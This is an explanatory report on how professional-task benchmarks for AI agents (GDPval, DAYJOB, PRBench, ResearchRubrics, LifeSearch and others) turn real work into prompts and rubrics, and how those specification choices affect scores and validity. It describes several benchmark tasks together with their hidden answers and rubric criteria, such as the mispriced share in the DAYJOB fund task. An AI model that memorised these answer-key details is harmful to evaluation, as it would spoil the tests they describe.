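# Specification choices in benchmarks built from professional tasks

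## What is a professional-task benchmark, and what is a specification choice?

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks and a fixed scoring method that researchers use to compare AI systems. A professional-task benchmark takes its tasks from paid work, such as writing a credit memo for a bank or fixing a company's software. Most systems tested on these tasks are agents, which are language models that can open files, run programs and work through many steps before submitting a result.

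### The parts of a task

A task gives the system a request (the written instructions) and a workspace (the files and tools for the work). The system produces a deliverable, such as a memo or a spreadsheet, and a grader scores it against a grading standard. The standard is often a rubric, which is a list of criteria, but in *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) experts instead ranked the deliverable against a human professional's work.

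*DAYJOB* (Finley, Panavas and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 130 healthcare and finance tasks, includes one task in which all the parts are easy to see. Someone preparing the first reports for a new client's investment fund asks for a short memo on whether any issue should stop the reports from going out that day. The workspace holds 13 files, including price files, two emails and the firm's rules on pricing sources. One share price is wrong because whoever entered it read the Bloomberg quote, which is in South African cents, as rand. The error overstates the holding's value by about $25.7 million. The grader, also an AI agent, marks each of the rubric's 20 criteria as met or unmet. The score is the fraction of criteria met, and the attempt passes only if it meets all 20, a rule known as strict pass.

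One of the 20 criteria requires the memo to recommend holding the reports until someone corrects the price. A memo that recommends holding them only until someone confirms the currency fails this criterion. An agent could find the error, quantify it correctly, meet the other 19 criteria and still fail the task. There are good reasons for the rule, but the request did not settle the question, so the benchmark's makers decided it. A specification choice is a decision of this kind, in which the makers decide what the client wants when real clients could have wanted different things or left the matter unsaid.

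Benchmark makers also choose what counts as the deliverable. *GDP.xlsx* (2026), a benchmark of questions about workbooks, grades only the agent's final message and ignores any file the agent creates, because its makers wanted to test comprehension separately from file production. By contrast, in *sudo L7* (Heiner, Niebres and colleagues, 2026), a set of 60 software-engineering tasks, the grader reads the whole record of the agent's actions as well as the result, and for some tasks the right result contains no code.

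Exam-style tests leave little room for any of this, because an answer key fixes the correct answer and there is no client with preferences about length or format. Such tests long dominated the field. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks published up to 2024 and found that 81.3% relied at least partly on exact matching with a correct answer, while fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks.

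### Goal, context and constraints

The intended specification is everything the grader judges the work against, whether or not the request states it. *AM-BENCH* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) divides it into a goal, a context and a set of constraints, written σ* = (g*, c*, k*). The goal covers the deliverable and what counts as finishing it. The context covers the people, sources and operating details the agent needs to produce it. The constraints are limits on how the agent may work: what it may open, what needs approval and what it must leave untouched. Each of the benchmark's 48 tasks has one full version of the request and six weakened ones, and all seven are graded against the same σ*.

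Suppose a manager asks an agent for "a summary of third-quarter sales for the board". The manager wants totals by region, figures from the finance department's ledger rather than the sales team's running sheet, and no customer names, because outside directors will read the summary. Each of these requirements can be in any of four places.

| Part | In the request | In the files | Only in the rubric | Nowhere |
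|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal: totals by region | The manager asks for them | Earlier board summaries all have a regional table | A criterion checks for the table, with no hint elsewhere | Nobody has decided, and graders follow their own taste |
| Context: the ledger is the right source | The manager names the file | A note from finance marks the ledger as final | A criterion accepts only the ledger's total, and no file explains why | Two records disagree and nobody has settled which is right |
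| Constraint: no customer names | The manager forbids them | The firm's policy on board papers forbids them | A criterion fails any summary with a customer's name in it | No text forbids them, and a summary with names passes |

Benchmarks differ in how much of a task's information they put in the request and how much in the input files. Finley and colleagues report that GDPval's public tasks average 337 words of request and 1.2 input files, while DAYJOB's healthcare tasks average 49 words and 20 files. When information is in the files instead of the request, the agent has to find it and sometimes choose between versions. In one DAYJOB task, a bank memo gives a borrowing rate of 3.25%, but a later chat message from the chief financial officer, supplied only as a screenshot, raises it to 5.25%.

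The rubric-only column is the contested one, though some makers use it openly. In *LifeSearch* (2026), a benchmark of research tasks from daily life and work, annotators label each criterion explicit if it checks something the request asks for, or implicit if it checks something reasonable that the request leaves out. *Relic* (2026), which includes an audit of benchmark validity, is stricter and holds that makers may hide test cases but should not hide requirements. It gives the example of a specification that calls for JSON and CSV support and an evaluator that also tests for YAML, a third data format.

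The strict rule suits software with a published specification. Applying it to the fund reports would defeat most of the purpose of the task, because the reviewer is supposed to find the currency error without being told about it. But office work can also have the problem seen in the YAML case. If a rubric required a PDF and neither the request, the files nor ordinary practice pointed to one, only a lucky guess would meet the criterion. An implicit criterion is fair if a competent professional could have worked it out from the same request and files.

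### Missing information and ambiguity

A request is underspecified when it omits part of the intended specification or states it ambiguously. Huang and colleagues have a small task in which the agent must count the lines in a file and submit the number. In their ambiguous version, the instruction is to "pick a suitable summary" of the file, which could mean a line count, a word count or a paragraph of prose. The version with missing information names the file and lists what the agent must not touch, but omits what to produce.

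They also have a task similar to the board summary, in which the agent must produce a sales report under a third-quarter policy, with returns excluded and totals by region. The full request identifies the authoritative source. The ambiguous version points to the available sources and leaves the agent to determine which context is appropriate. The version with missing information omits that guidance.

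Usage varies. *LHAW* (Pu, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reserves "underspecification" for missing information and treats ambiguity as a separate problem. It also divides a request into four parts (goal, constraint, input and context). Under this division, a rule for excluding returns would be a constraint, while Huang and colleagues would more naturally class it as context. Using "underspecification" for both faults is more convenient, because one short request often has both. In the manager's request, "third-quarter" is ambiguous if the firm's financial year does not follow the calendar, and the length is missing.

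A request can look complete even when information is missing. Pu and colleagues give the example of a request for all users between 18 and 34. Without the ages, this becomes a request for all users, which is complete and easy to carry out but is not what the client wanted. They exclude such cases from their benchmark as new tasks. Similarly, an agent can do everything the manager's words ask for in the board summary by reporting one national total. Only someone who knows the intended specification can tell that the regions are missing, and in a benchmark the makers wrote that specification.

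Users do leave such details out. Wen, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *How Specific Do I Need to Be?*, collected two weeks of conversations between three junior researchers and a research agent, a system that searches the literature and writes a report with citations. They selected conversations in which the user rephrased a question after seeing an answer. In 176 of the 203 pairs of first and final questions, the final question contained information absent from the first. Among those 176 pairs, the first question lacked a limit of scope, such as a period or a place, in 45% of cases, a precise technical term in 37%, and a preference about the answer in 33%. Three people are a small sample, and the selection favours questions that had gone badly, so the figures are more reliable evidence of what users omit than of how often they omit it.

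### The board summary in two versions

The manager's one line leaves at least five choices open:

- Length. Directors with a thick pack to read may want a page; a finance committee may want ten.
- Regional breakdown. One total, or a table by region?
- Late returns. A customer buys in September and sends the goods back in October. The firm can deduct the sale from the third quarter or book the return in the fourth.
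- File format. A Word document, slides, a PDF, or text to paste into an email.
- A suspicious figure. September sales in the western region are ten times those of August, as if someone had typed an extra zero. The agent can report the figure as it stands, correct it, flag it, or hold the summary back until someone has checked.

The brief version of the task is the manager's line and a folder of files. A fully specified version might read:

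> Write a one-page Word summary of sales from 1 July to 30 September for the board. Use the finance ledger. Give the total and a table by region. Deduct goods returned by 15 October. The September figure for the western region looks ten times too high. Check it against the invoices, use the invoiced amount, and explain the correction in a footnote. Do not name customers.

This version tests execution. The agent has to read a ledger correctly, apply a rule about returns, and follow instructions on form. A three-page summary clearly fails. The brief version tests whether the agent can work out what a board needs, look for earlier summaries in the folder, notice the odd figure, and make and state a sensible assumption about returns. It also requires more work from the benchmark's makers, who have to supply files that settle the open points or write a rubric that accepts several answers. Otherwise,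 part of the score measures how closely the agent's taste happens to match theirs.

Unlike an instruction about length, which still leaves the agent a page to write, an instruction to check the suspicious figure for the western region gives away what the agent is meant to discover. This sets the figure apart from the other four items. Ten of the 60 tasks that Heiner and colleagues built contain a false premise for the agent to refute, and a request that pointed it out would leave little to test. A request can therefore specify the form exactly without mentioning a trap, so "well specified" is too coarse a description of it. More suspicion is not always better, so how much checking and querying the client wants is also a specification choice. In the fund task, for example, one criterion fails a memo that calls a correctly priced shareholding wrong because of a recent stock split.

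### Construct, content and criterion validity

Validity, a term from psychological testing, refers to whether a score means what people take it to mean. In *Measurement to Meaning*, Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues (2025) argue that validity depends on the claim someone wants to support with a score, and that wider claims need stronger evidence. Suppose a benchmark consists of a hundred tasks like the fully specified board summary, and an agent passes 95 of them. This score supports the claim that the agent can follow a detailed brief about sales data. Claiming that a manager can send it a one-line request and forward the result to the board would require much more evidence.

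Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the ability it claims to measure. If the hundred tasks are presented as a measure of "preparing board papers", their construct validity is weak, because an agent can score well without deciding what directors need to know. A benchmark of brief requests can instead score a capable agent too low, if its rubrics penalise reasonable choices that its makers didn't prefer.

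Content validity is the extent to which a benchmark's tasks cover the job. A hundred sales summaries with clean ledgers, no disputed returns and no implausible figures would cover only the easy part of the job, however carefully the makers graded them.

Criterion validity is the degree to which scores predict an outcome outside the test. For the board summary, that outcome could be the share of summaries that managers send on without rework. In *Measurement Without Validity*, Caban (2026) describes predictive criterion validity as whether a score forecasts performance in real deployment. He counts both content and criterion validity as evidence for construct validity, while Salaudeen and colleagues treat the three as separate. Reading the tasks and the rubric can reveal a good deal about content validity, but assessing criterion validity requires data from actual managers and boards.

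Specification choices thus raise two questions. The first is how much scores would change, and whether the same systems would still come out ahead, if the makers had decided the open points differently or had told the agent less about them. The second is whether an agent that does well when the request specifies the length and how to handle the returns and the odd figure also does well for a manager who has decided none of these.

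## How does a piece of real work become a benchmark prompt?

Benchmark makers decide much of what the client wants before anyone writes a rubric, when they choose which jobs to collect and turn each one into a request. OpenAI's GDPval is a useful example because Patwardhan and colleagues describe the steps from national economic statistics to a finished prompt.

### Choosing the occupations

GDPval covers 44 occupations whose workers together earn about $3 trillion a year. The occupations come from the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US GDP. Within each sector, GDPval includes up to five occupations, those with the highest total pay among the ones classed as predominantly digital.

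The task lists came from O*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of occupations, and the model GPT-4o labelled each task as mainly manual or mainly digital knowledge work. An occupation counted as digital if digital tasks made up at least 60% of its total, weighted by importance, frequency and relevance. Lawyers and software developers scored 100%. Counter and rental clerks only just qualified, at 64%. One of the clerks' tasks labelled as manual was greeting customers and discussing the type, quality and quantity of goods they wanted to rent, which is how a clerk finds out what the client wants.

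The benchmark uses pay to select occupations, but not to weight them. General and operations managers earn about $477 billion a year in total and concierges about $1.8 billion, yet the full set of 1,320 tasks has 30 from each.

### Writing and reviewing the request

The task writers had at least four years' experience in their occupation and 14 on average. OpenAI accepted roughly one applicant in ten. Each writer first had to complete a practice task to a reviewer's satisfaction.

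According to OpenAI's *Measuring the performance of our models on real-world tasks* (2025), the deliverable behind each task is either an actual piece of work or something constructed along similar lines. Professionals who knew how to do the job wrote the requests, and they were generally not the clients who had originally asked for the work. They know which questions came up during the job and how they were resolved, so they can answer them in advance without noticing. On their conference poster, Patwardhan and colleagues describe the tasks as built from real work requests, so some of the clients' phrasing may survive. The public release contains only the finished prompts and their files, so an outsider cannot compare a prompt with the client's original message.

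OpenAI's models then screened each submission and flagged tasks that belonged to a different occupation, were not done mainly on a computer, seemed to take only five minutes or lacked files. Writers could ignore these flags. Each task next went to at least three human reviewers, and to five on average. A generalist checked the task against the project's requirements. A reviewer from the occupation then checked that the task was representative and that "another member of the occupation" could complete it with the context provided. A third reviewer went back and forth with the writer until the task met the project's standards.

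The occupation reviewer's second check strongly affects how much a request contains. The manager's one-line request for the board summary is enough for her own assistant, who has prepared several of these and knows that the finance ledger is the right source and that the directors want a table by region. Someone who prepares board papers at another company knows neither. A reviewer who imagines that person doing the job will ask which file to use and how to break down the total, and the writer will add a sentence to answer each question. Each addition makes the task fairer, but after three rounds the request looks much like the fully specified version.

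Writers could have met the rule by supplying files instead, such as last quarter's summary, but a sentence is quicker to write than a realistic file. About a third of GDPval's tasks also need no reference file, so their requests have to contain everything.

Reviewers are also more likely to withhold approval over a missing fact than an unnecessary one. OpenAI wanted each task to be clear for evaluation, which favours detail too, since graders can more easily compare two deliverables when the request states what they should contain. The check on representativeness could have reduced the detail if reviewers had objected that no client would write so much.

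### Two prompts, sentence by sentence

The poster prints one nine-sentence GDPval prompt in full. In it, a concierge at a private golf club in Hawaii has to write a standard operating procedure listing the steps for staff to follow when booking stays through the "hale club".

| Sentence | Content | What it settles for the worker |
|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | The worker is a concierge, and the team manages hale club reservations | The worker's role, but nothing about the document |
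| 3 | The hale club is a secondary membership for people who are buying or building a home there | Background that the club's own staff would have |
| 4 | Create a formatted procedure as a PDF | The type of document and the file format |
| 5 | Outline the steps for a reservation and include screenshots | The main content, and whether to illustrate it |
| 6 | Include all necessary steps, tools and systems | Completeness matters more than brevity |
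| 7 | Use one named file for the instructions and another for the screenshots | The sources |
| 8 | Make it easy to follow, professionally branded, and suitable for print and screen | Part of the design, though not what the branding should look like |
| 9 | The concierge team will use it as an official reference | The readers and the purpose |

Sentence 3 is probably there because of the review rule. A head concierge would have no reason to explain the hale club to her own team, but a concierge from a hotel in Chicago would need the explanation. Sentence 7 means the worker doesn't have to search for sources. The worker still has to arrange the material, write it clearly and make it look professional, which takes skill, but the prompt already answers most of the questions a colleague might have asked.

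Artificial Analysis, a company that runs its own tests of AI models, includes a longer prompt from the public tasks in its *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark*. The worker is the monitor technician for a touring band and has to draw a stage plot, a one-page diagram that venues use to set up microphones and speakers. About half of the prompt describes the band, including who sings, who listens through in-ear monitors, and that the bass player likes a microphone for occasional banter. A technician on the tour would already know all this, but a stranger couldn't draw the plot without it. The description provides that context without making any of the technician's decisions.

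The sentences about form require a landscape PDF with the front of the stage at the bottom, and lists of inputs and outputs side by side at the top. They also require the worker to number the wedges, the floor speakers that face the performers, counterclockwise from stage right. In the original job, the technician probably made these decisions, because the band's management needs a plot that venues can use and has little reason to care which way the numbers run. The author has turned that professional judgement into instructions for someone else. The prompt also excludes extra drum and instrument microphones because each venue's engineers will handle them. A careful technician would otherwise have to ask about them.

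The prompt leaves some trade knowledge unexplained, including the term "stage right." Stage right is the performers' right as they face the audience, so on this plot it is on the left of the page. A worker who misread the term would draw the whole band in mirror image.

Both prompts were public examples chosen for display, so they may be tidier than the average task.

### What the specification ratings measure

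The experts who graded the deliverables also rated how specific each request was. They rated a request "well specified" if its instructions closely matched real-world expectations of clarity and detail. For the gold subset, the 220 tasks that OpenAI released publicly, Patwardhan and colleagues report that 89.07% were well specified, 8.28% underspecified and 2.66% overspecified. The figures for the full set are almost the same, at 89.34%, 8.41% and 2.26%.

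In their list of limitations, however, they call the tasks "precisely-specified and one-shot". They explain that the prompt gives the full context, whereas in real life it often takes effort to work out the context and decide what to work on. This seems at first to conflict with the statement that nine in ten prompts match real-world expectations, since real requests are often not precise by this account.

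There is no conflict if "expectations" refers to what professionals would want from a good brief rather than what they usually get. A rater can judge from the finished prompt whether it is workable, whether its instructions contradict each other and whether any detail is absurd, but cannot see what the client originally wrote. A rater who has just read what the hale club is also cannot easily judge how puzzling the request would have been without that sentence. The 89% is therefore good evidence that professionals could work from these prompts, but weak evidence about how clients write.

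The experts' ratings are some evidence that the prompts resemble real requests. Some clients write long briefs, for example in tenders, and an experienced professional would probably notice a prompt that no client could have written. Experts also rated the gold tasks 4.50 out of 5 on average for representativeness, but a task can be typical of an occupation even if the wording of its request is not.

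A better test would start from the original messages. Researchers could remove the names, show professionals both the original and the finished prompt, and ask which one looks more like the requests they receive. They could also count the questions that a worker asks before starting.

In 8% of ratings, raters found the request underspecified, even though the prompts had passed a review meant to catch missing context. Comparing models' results on these tasks with their results on the rest would be a simple first way to see how missing information affects performance. Patwardhan and colleagues break down win rates by sector, occupation, file type and length of task, but not by specification rating. They did rerun GPT-5 on deliberately shortened prompts, and its results got worse.

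### Selecting work that can stand alone

GDPval excludes tasks that involve extensive tacit knowledge, access to personally identifiable information, proprietary software or communication between people. It would therefore contain an unusually large share of well-described jobs even if every writer had copied the client's words exactly.

These exclusions have practical reasons. OpenAI could not publish a client's private records, and it told contributors not to submit personal, confidential or proprietary material. When reviewers found some anyway, contributors replaced it with realistic fictional data. But a short request works in an office because the missing information is available elsewhere. The manager can ask for the board summary in one line because her assistant remembers the last one, can open the firm's sales system, and can ask her about late returns. A job like this is hard to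 separate from its context, so a rule that favours self-contained work will tend to exclude the jobs that clients can request most briefly.

In a related example from OpenAI, a lawyer may have to talk to a client before deciding that a legal brief is the right way to help. By the time the job becomes a benchmark task, someone has already made that decision, and the prompt is a request for a brief.

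Counts of the topics covered do not show this loss. The gold subset includes 26 of O*NET's 41 general work activities and 208 of its 1,470 more detailed tasks, but a legal brief counts the same whether the client knew what they wanted or the lawyer spent a week finding out. This matters especially for managers, whose occupations qualified as digital. They do much of their work by talking to people, and the remaining tasks cover only what they could do alone at a desk.

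### Cases written by experts and jobs posted by clients

For *The AI Productivity Index* (2025), or APEX, Vidgen, Fennelly and colleagues instead asked experienced professionals to write 200 cases in investment banking, management consulting, law and primary medical care. The experts wrote prompts that reflected valuable tasks from their daily work, then wrote a rubric for each one.

In APEX, the expert imagines a client, drawing on years of requests from real ones, so the prompt doesn't preserve any particular client's words. This helps with grading, because an expert who finds that a criterion has no basis in the prompt can change either of them. However, the expert's idea of a good answer can shape both the prompt and the criteria. A newer benchmark, APEX-Agents, has longer tasks set in simulated professional offices with several applications. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking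 Methodology* lists 452 tasks in the company's version.

*SWE-Lancer* (2025), by Miserendino, Wang and colleagues, contains more than 1,400 software jobs that clients posted on the freelance site Upwork, with real payments totalling $1 million. Prices run from $50 for a small fix to $32,000 for a new feature. In one group of tasks, a model receives the code and a description of a problem and writes a solution, which engineers check with tests that imitate a user's actions. In the other group, the model acts as a manager and chooses between freelancers' proposals, and the correct answer is the one the original manager chose.

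The manager tasks preserve a rare record of what a client actually decided. The prices are also real, whereas Patwardhan and colleagues estimate the value of a GDPval task by multiplying the hours it takes by the median wage. For the written jobs, though, tests that engineers wrote afterwards still determine what counts as a solution.

Clients who post freelance jobs are writing for strangers, who need enough information to decide whether to take the job. Their postings therefore have to meet something like GDPval's rule about another member of the occupation, while a message to an employee of ten years does not. SWE-Lancer preserves clients' words better than the other two benchmarks do, but those words were written for outsiders, and most come from software work at one company, Expensify.

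| Benchmark | Who writes the request | What it keeps | What it loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPval | A professional, with revisions after review | A job from actual practice and a professional's deliverable | The original message and the conversation around it |
| APEX | An expert who writes a new case | The expert's experience of what clients ask for | Any particular client, and any record of what that client accepted |
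| SWE-Lancer | The client's side, for an open market | The posted description, the price and, in manager tasks, the client's choice | Questions and answers after the posting, and work that never reaches a freelance site |

### GDPval's results and its successors

GDPval's main score is the share of deliverables that experts judge to be as good as or better than a professional's. At launch in September 2025, Claude Opus 4.1 led with 47.6%. In their poster for the ICLR 2026 machine-learning conference, Patwardhan and colleagues reported roughly 74% for the best model. Both figures are now out of date, and both apply to requests that a stranger in the same occupation could complete without asking questions.

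Models most often lost because they failed to follow the instructions fully. At launch, experts' comments pointed to missing required content in 5.4% of GPT-5's deliverables and to factual errors in 2.2%. This partly reflects how the prompts were written, since a request with twenty instructions gives graders many possible omissions to find. If the request were one line long, they would pay more attention to whether the model had chosen sensible content. Not all the losses were serious. When other experts reviewed GPT-5's losing deliverables, the most common rating was "acceptable but subpar", and about 29% of ratings were "bad" or "catastrophic".

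Patwardhan and colleagues also estimate how much time a professional could save by letting a model try first. The expected time is

T = M + R + (1 − w)H

where M is the time the model takes, R is the time needed to review its work, w is the model's win rate, and H is the time the professional would need to do the job alone. On average H was 404 minutes and R was 109. GPT-5 took under five minutes and had a win rate of 39%, so T comes to about 360 minutes, a saving of roughly 44.

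The formula leaves out the time spent writing the request. A professional who spent an hour turning a vague assignment into a GDPval-style prompt would lose more time than the 44 minutes GPT-5 saved. That figure is out of date because better models save more, but the calculation should still include the time spent on specification.

OpenAI said at GDPval's launch that it planned to add interactive tasks and tasks that involve working through ambiguity. The original 220 public tasks remain in use. Artificial Analysis runs them as GDPval-AA, in which a panel of judges compares models' deliverables in pairs and converts the results into Elo ratings, which are also used to rank chess players. In June 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) reset the scale against human work, but version 2.1 fixes it to a model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, at 1600 points. On a leaderboard with models released as late as November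 2026, Claude Opus 5.5 scores 1866, Muse Wonder Full 1857 and Kimi K3.1 Pro 1856, each give or take about 25 points. These scores are too close to separate the three models, and they do not measure how often an expert would prefer a model's work to a person's.

Artificial Analysis no longer counts GDPval-AA towards its main index of model ability. Most of the weight for knowledge work now goes to AA-Briefcase, a set of 91 tasks from four simulated projects that each last several weeks. The tasks come with thousands of source files, including chat exports, emails and interview transcripts, so an agent has to find much of the context that a GDPval writer would have put in the prompt. Every request still lists the exact names of the files to submit. The agent cannot ask the user questions and is instructed to record any assumptions when it submits the work.

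## What do scoring rubrics require that the prompt does not say?

A finished request does not specify what a good answer contains, so many benchmarks give graders a rubric, an idea that comes from educational measurement. In *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*, a survey of rubrics for language models, Chen, Han and colleagues (2026) describe one type, "implicit-expectation" rubrics, that covers what users expect but never state. These expectations are also specification choices, and the agent never sees the rubric that contains them.

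### From a good answer to a score

The author of a rubric starts with an idea of a good answer and breaks it into short statements, such as "the summary gives total sales of $4.2 million". Each statement should check one thing and include everything the grader needs to check it. The author then gives each criterion a weight according to its importance. A person or, more often, a language model marks each criterion as met or unmet, and the score is

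S = Σ wᵢgᵢ / Σ⁺ wᵢ

where wᵢ is the weight of criterion i, gᵢ is 1 if the deliverable meets the criterion and 0 if it does not, and Σ⁺ adds up only the positive weights. A criterion with a negative weight describes a fault, and a deliverable with that fault loses points.

Suppose the manager asks for a one-page summary of third-quarter sales with a table by region and does not mention the goods customers returned in October. The rubric's author thinks the board should know about these returns and adds a criterion for them.

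| Criterion | Weight | In the request? | Response A | Response B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gives the correct total | 5 | Yes | Met | Met |
| Breaks sales down by region | 3 | Yes | Met | Missed |
| Flags the late returns | 5 | No | Missed | Met |
| Fits on one page | 2 | Yes | Met | Met |
| Score | | | 10/15 (67%) | 12/15 (80%) |

Response A does everything the manager asked but scores lower than Response B, which lacks the table she asked for. If the author had given the returns criterion a weight of 1, A would have scored 10/11 (91%) and B 8/11 (73%). In general, if that criterion has weight r, A scores 10/(10 + r) and B scores (7 + r)/(10 + r), so A scores higher whenever r is below 3, and it would have a perfect score if the criterion were removed.

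Either weight can be reasonable, depending on the size of the returns. If they amount to a fifth of the quarter's sales, a board that relies on A's total could approve a dividend the firm cannot afford. If they amount to 0.1%, most directors would rather have the table. An author can check the files and set the weight accordingly. If the author instead chooses 5 because returns usually matter, the manager might have chosen differently, and people who read the leaderboard see only the resulting score.

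The wording of a criterion also affects the score. Suppose the author also wants to keep customers' names out of the summary, and A names no customers. If the criterion is "names a customer", with a weight of −5, A stays at 10/15, or 67%. If it is "names no customers", with a weight of 5, A rises to 15/20, or 75%. *PRBench* (Akyürek, Gosai and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of law and finance questions, corrects for this when comparing categories of criteria. It subtracts the total of the negative weights from both the numerator and denominator, which gives A 75% under either wording. Its main results use the uncorrected formula.

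### When every criterion has to be met

Under a strict pass rule, such as DAYJOB's, the weights make no difference, and both A and B fail. The rule becomes very demanding as rubrics get longer. If an agent has a 97% chance of meeting each of 50 criteria, and the results are independent of one another, its chance of meeting them all is

0.97⁵⁰ ≈ 0.22

or about 22%. With 20 criteria the chance would be 54%. To pass nine in ten tasks with 50 criteria, the agent would have to meet each criterion 99.8% of the time.

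Real errors are rarely independent. An agent that takes its figures from the wrong file will probably get the total, the regional table and the comparison with last year wrong. When errors cluster, more attempts have none, so the pass rate is usually higher than the formula gives. With the same 97% average, the pass rate could reach 97% if every error fell in the same 3% of attempts.

A few implicit criteria can cause most of the failures. Suppose 45 of 50 criteria check things the request asks for, and the agent meets each of these 99% of the time. It meets each of the other five, which are implicit, 80% of the time. On average, it still meets about 97% of the criteria. If the criteria are independent, the agent follows every explicit instruction in 64% of attempts but passes, by meeting all 50 criteria, in only 21%. Someone who saw only the pass rate might conclude that the agent rarely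 follows instructions.

Strict pass makes sense when a single error can spoil the product, such as a share price in the wrong currency in the fund reports, but less sense when one of the 50 criteria is a layout preference. Benchmark makers could apply the rule only to essential criteria, but they would then have to decide which ones are essential.

### Explicit and implicit criteria in ResearchRubrics

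Sharma, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *RESEARCHRUBRICS*, make that decision for each of 2,593 criteria. Their benchmark has 101 requests for research agents, based on ideas from user forums, question-and-answer sites and brainstorming. One person wrote each request and its rubric, a second reviewed both and revised them with the first, and a third made the final adjustments. Sharma and colleagues call these people experts, meaning that they have a strong background in science or technology and are skilled at designing tasks. They worked only on subjects they knew, but were not necessarily specialists in them.

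Each criterion belongs to one of six categories:

- Explicit requirements: the points the request asks for.
- Implicit requirements: points that a well-informed person would expect anyway. An explanation of a medical treatment, for example, should mention side effects or costs.
- Synthesis: conclusions that connect several sources.
- References: citations that are specific and support the claims.
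- Communication: clear organisation and a suitable tone.
- Instruction following: limits such as a format or a forbidden topic.

The explicit and implicit categories dominate the benchmark. Weights of 4 or 5, positive or negative, mark a criterion as mandatory. A response that misses a positive mandatory criterion is fundamentally flawed, and one that meets a negative mandatory criterion contains an error serious enough to invalidate it or make it harmful. Weights from −3 to 3 mark optional criteria. Changing the weight of the late returns criterion from 5 to 1 would turn it from a mandatory criterion into a small bonus.

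The grader can also give half credit for a partly met criterion, so gᵢ can be 0.5. With half credit, Google's Gemini agent scored 67.7%, OpenAI's 66.4% and Perplexity's 56.6%. When partly met criteria counted as unmet, the scores fell to 61.5%, 59.7% and 48.7%. All three were 2025 products and are now out of date.

Implicit and synthesis criteria together accounted for 45–50% of failures, and Sharma and colleagues conclude that the agents consistently failed to infer unstated requirements. The figure does not establish this, because it is a share of failures, not a failure rate. For each task, they divide the failed criteria in a category by the failed criteria in all categories, then average over the tasks that include the category. Suppose a rubric has 12 implicit criteria and 3 on references, and an agent misses a third of each. It fails 4 implicit criteria and 1 on references, so implicit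 criteria make up 80% of its failures even though it did equally badly on both. Testing whether agents are worse at unstated requirements would require dividing the failed implicit criteria by all the implicit criteria.

Most failures on implicit requirements involved optional criteria, while most failures on explicit requirements and synthesis involved mandatory ones. Sharma and colleagues infer that the agents met the basic unstated requirements but missed refinements that distinguish professional work from adequate work. This is plausible, but the same pattern would appear if most implicit criteria were optional to begin with. Optional, unstated criteria also leave the most room for a rubric author's personal preferences, so another author might not have included some of the missed refinements.

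The length of a request is an unreliable guide to how much its rubric has to add. The team rated 17 of the requests as highly exploratory, meaning that at least three key factors were unspecified, and these averaged 130 words. The 29 requests that the team considered fully specified averaged 76 words. People with complicated problems may describe their situation at length without saying what they want from the answer.

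### Who decided what the client expected?

In ResearchRubrics, the person who wrote the request also wrote the first list of unstated expectations. In PRBench, specialists do both. Its 182 contributors wrote 1,100 tasks, drawing on questions that they or their clients would ask. The lawyers had law degrees, and the finance contributors had a master's degree, a professional qualification or at least six years' experience. Each task has 10 to 30 criteria with weights from −10 to 10. A second expert reviewed and edited the work. One category of criteria, "Supplemental Insight", rewards relevant information beyond the main question.

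In one legal task, a New Hampshire lawyer whose client faces a felony charge for filming a police officer asks for the best pretrial strategy. One criterion gives 10 points for citing *Glik v. Cunniffe*, a 2011 decision from the federal appeals circuit that includes New Hampshire. The lawyer did not mention the case, but finding the relevant precedent is part of the job. Another lawyer could look up the decision and check whether it applies, so the criterion does not depend on the rubric writer's taste.

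A finance task is more debatable. The user first asks how to keep a bank's liquidity coverage ratio above the legal minimum without forced asset sales. The ratio compares the assets the bank can easily sell with the cash it would lose in 30 days of stress. After a reply, the user asks for early warning triggers and exact steps, and gives three examples of steps: better collateral, pre-arranged funding and internal fees. The rubric has 17 criteria worth 124 points. The criterion for internal fees, which covers extra charges for trades that worsen liquidity, is worth 3 points. Two things the user did not ask for are worth 7 points each: assigning each step to a role within the bank, and stating at least five assumptions from a list of seven.

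Another criterion in the same task gives 10 points for naming four particular steps, one of which is "portfolio rotation/asset sales". An expert could defend this criterion, because a sale that the bank plans in advance is not a forced sale. But an agent that left out asset sales because the user wanted to avoid them would lose 8% of the available points.

Akyürek and colleagues had other experts check the criteria, and these experts agreed with 93.9% of them. This is good evidence that the rubrics contain few errors, although the remaining 6.1% comes to about one criterion per task. It is weaker evidence that experts would expect a response to meet each criterion, because these experts judged whether the criteria were accurate, well constructed and relevant to the task. An expert could agree that the criterion about roles is relevant without having expected a response to meet it.

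At publication, the best models, which date from 2025, scored 0.51 in finance and 0.50 in law. They did better at following instructions than at showing how they had reached their conclusions.

*LifeSearch* labels each of its 4,014 criteria as explicit or implicit, which makes the unstated requirements easier to examine. Each criterion also has a "must have" or "nice to have" label and a separate weight between 0 and 1. Crowd workers wrote the first version of each request. Expert annotators, who were full-time employees, then expanded the request and wrote its rubric. They could therefore move any requirement between the request and the rubric, and the implicit criteria are the ones they chose to leave out of the request.

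Some implicit criteria follow closely from the prompt's wording. One prompt is a request for a checkable series of population figures for the Chinese city of Kunshan. An implicit criterion requires a web address for the source of each figure, because a reader cannot easily check a number without its source.

In another task, a parent or student comparing two American universities asks for the middle range of admitted students' SAT scores and its midpoint. An implicit "must have" criterion requires the agent to calculate the midpoint as the average of the 25th and 75th percentiles and to state that rule. The word "midpoint" already implies the calculation, but not the need to explain it, so an agent that gave two correct midpoints without stating the rule would fail the whole criterion. Another printed criterion for this task requires a table with one row per school. The annotators labelled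 it implicit, but the user asked for the figures "aligned for each school", so another annotator might have called it explicit.

*LifeSearch* instructs agents to list every explicit sub-requirement before finishing and tells them that the score depends on "the exact facts asked for". An agent that takes this literally has little reason to explain a midpoint. The annotators also tightened tasks that proved too easy, which keeps the benchmark difficult but creates pressure to add requirements for the benchmark's sake instead of the user's.

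*DRBench Pro* (Huang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) goes furthest in separating the request from the rubric. For each of 48 topics, such as the temperance movement, the model Claude Opus 4.8 selected links from the topic's Wikipedia article, then links from those pages, up to three steps away. It grouped the results into research cases and wrote a request for each, under instructions that discouraged listing the hidden items. It also wrote one criterion per link, about 306 per case, to check whether the report covers the relationship between the two linked pages.

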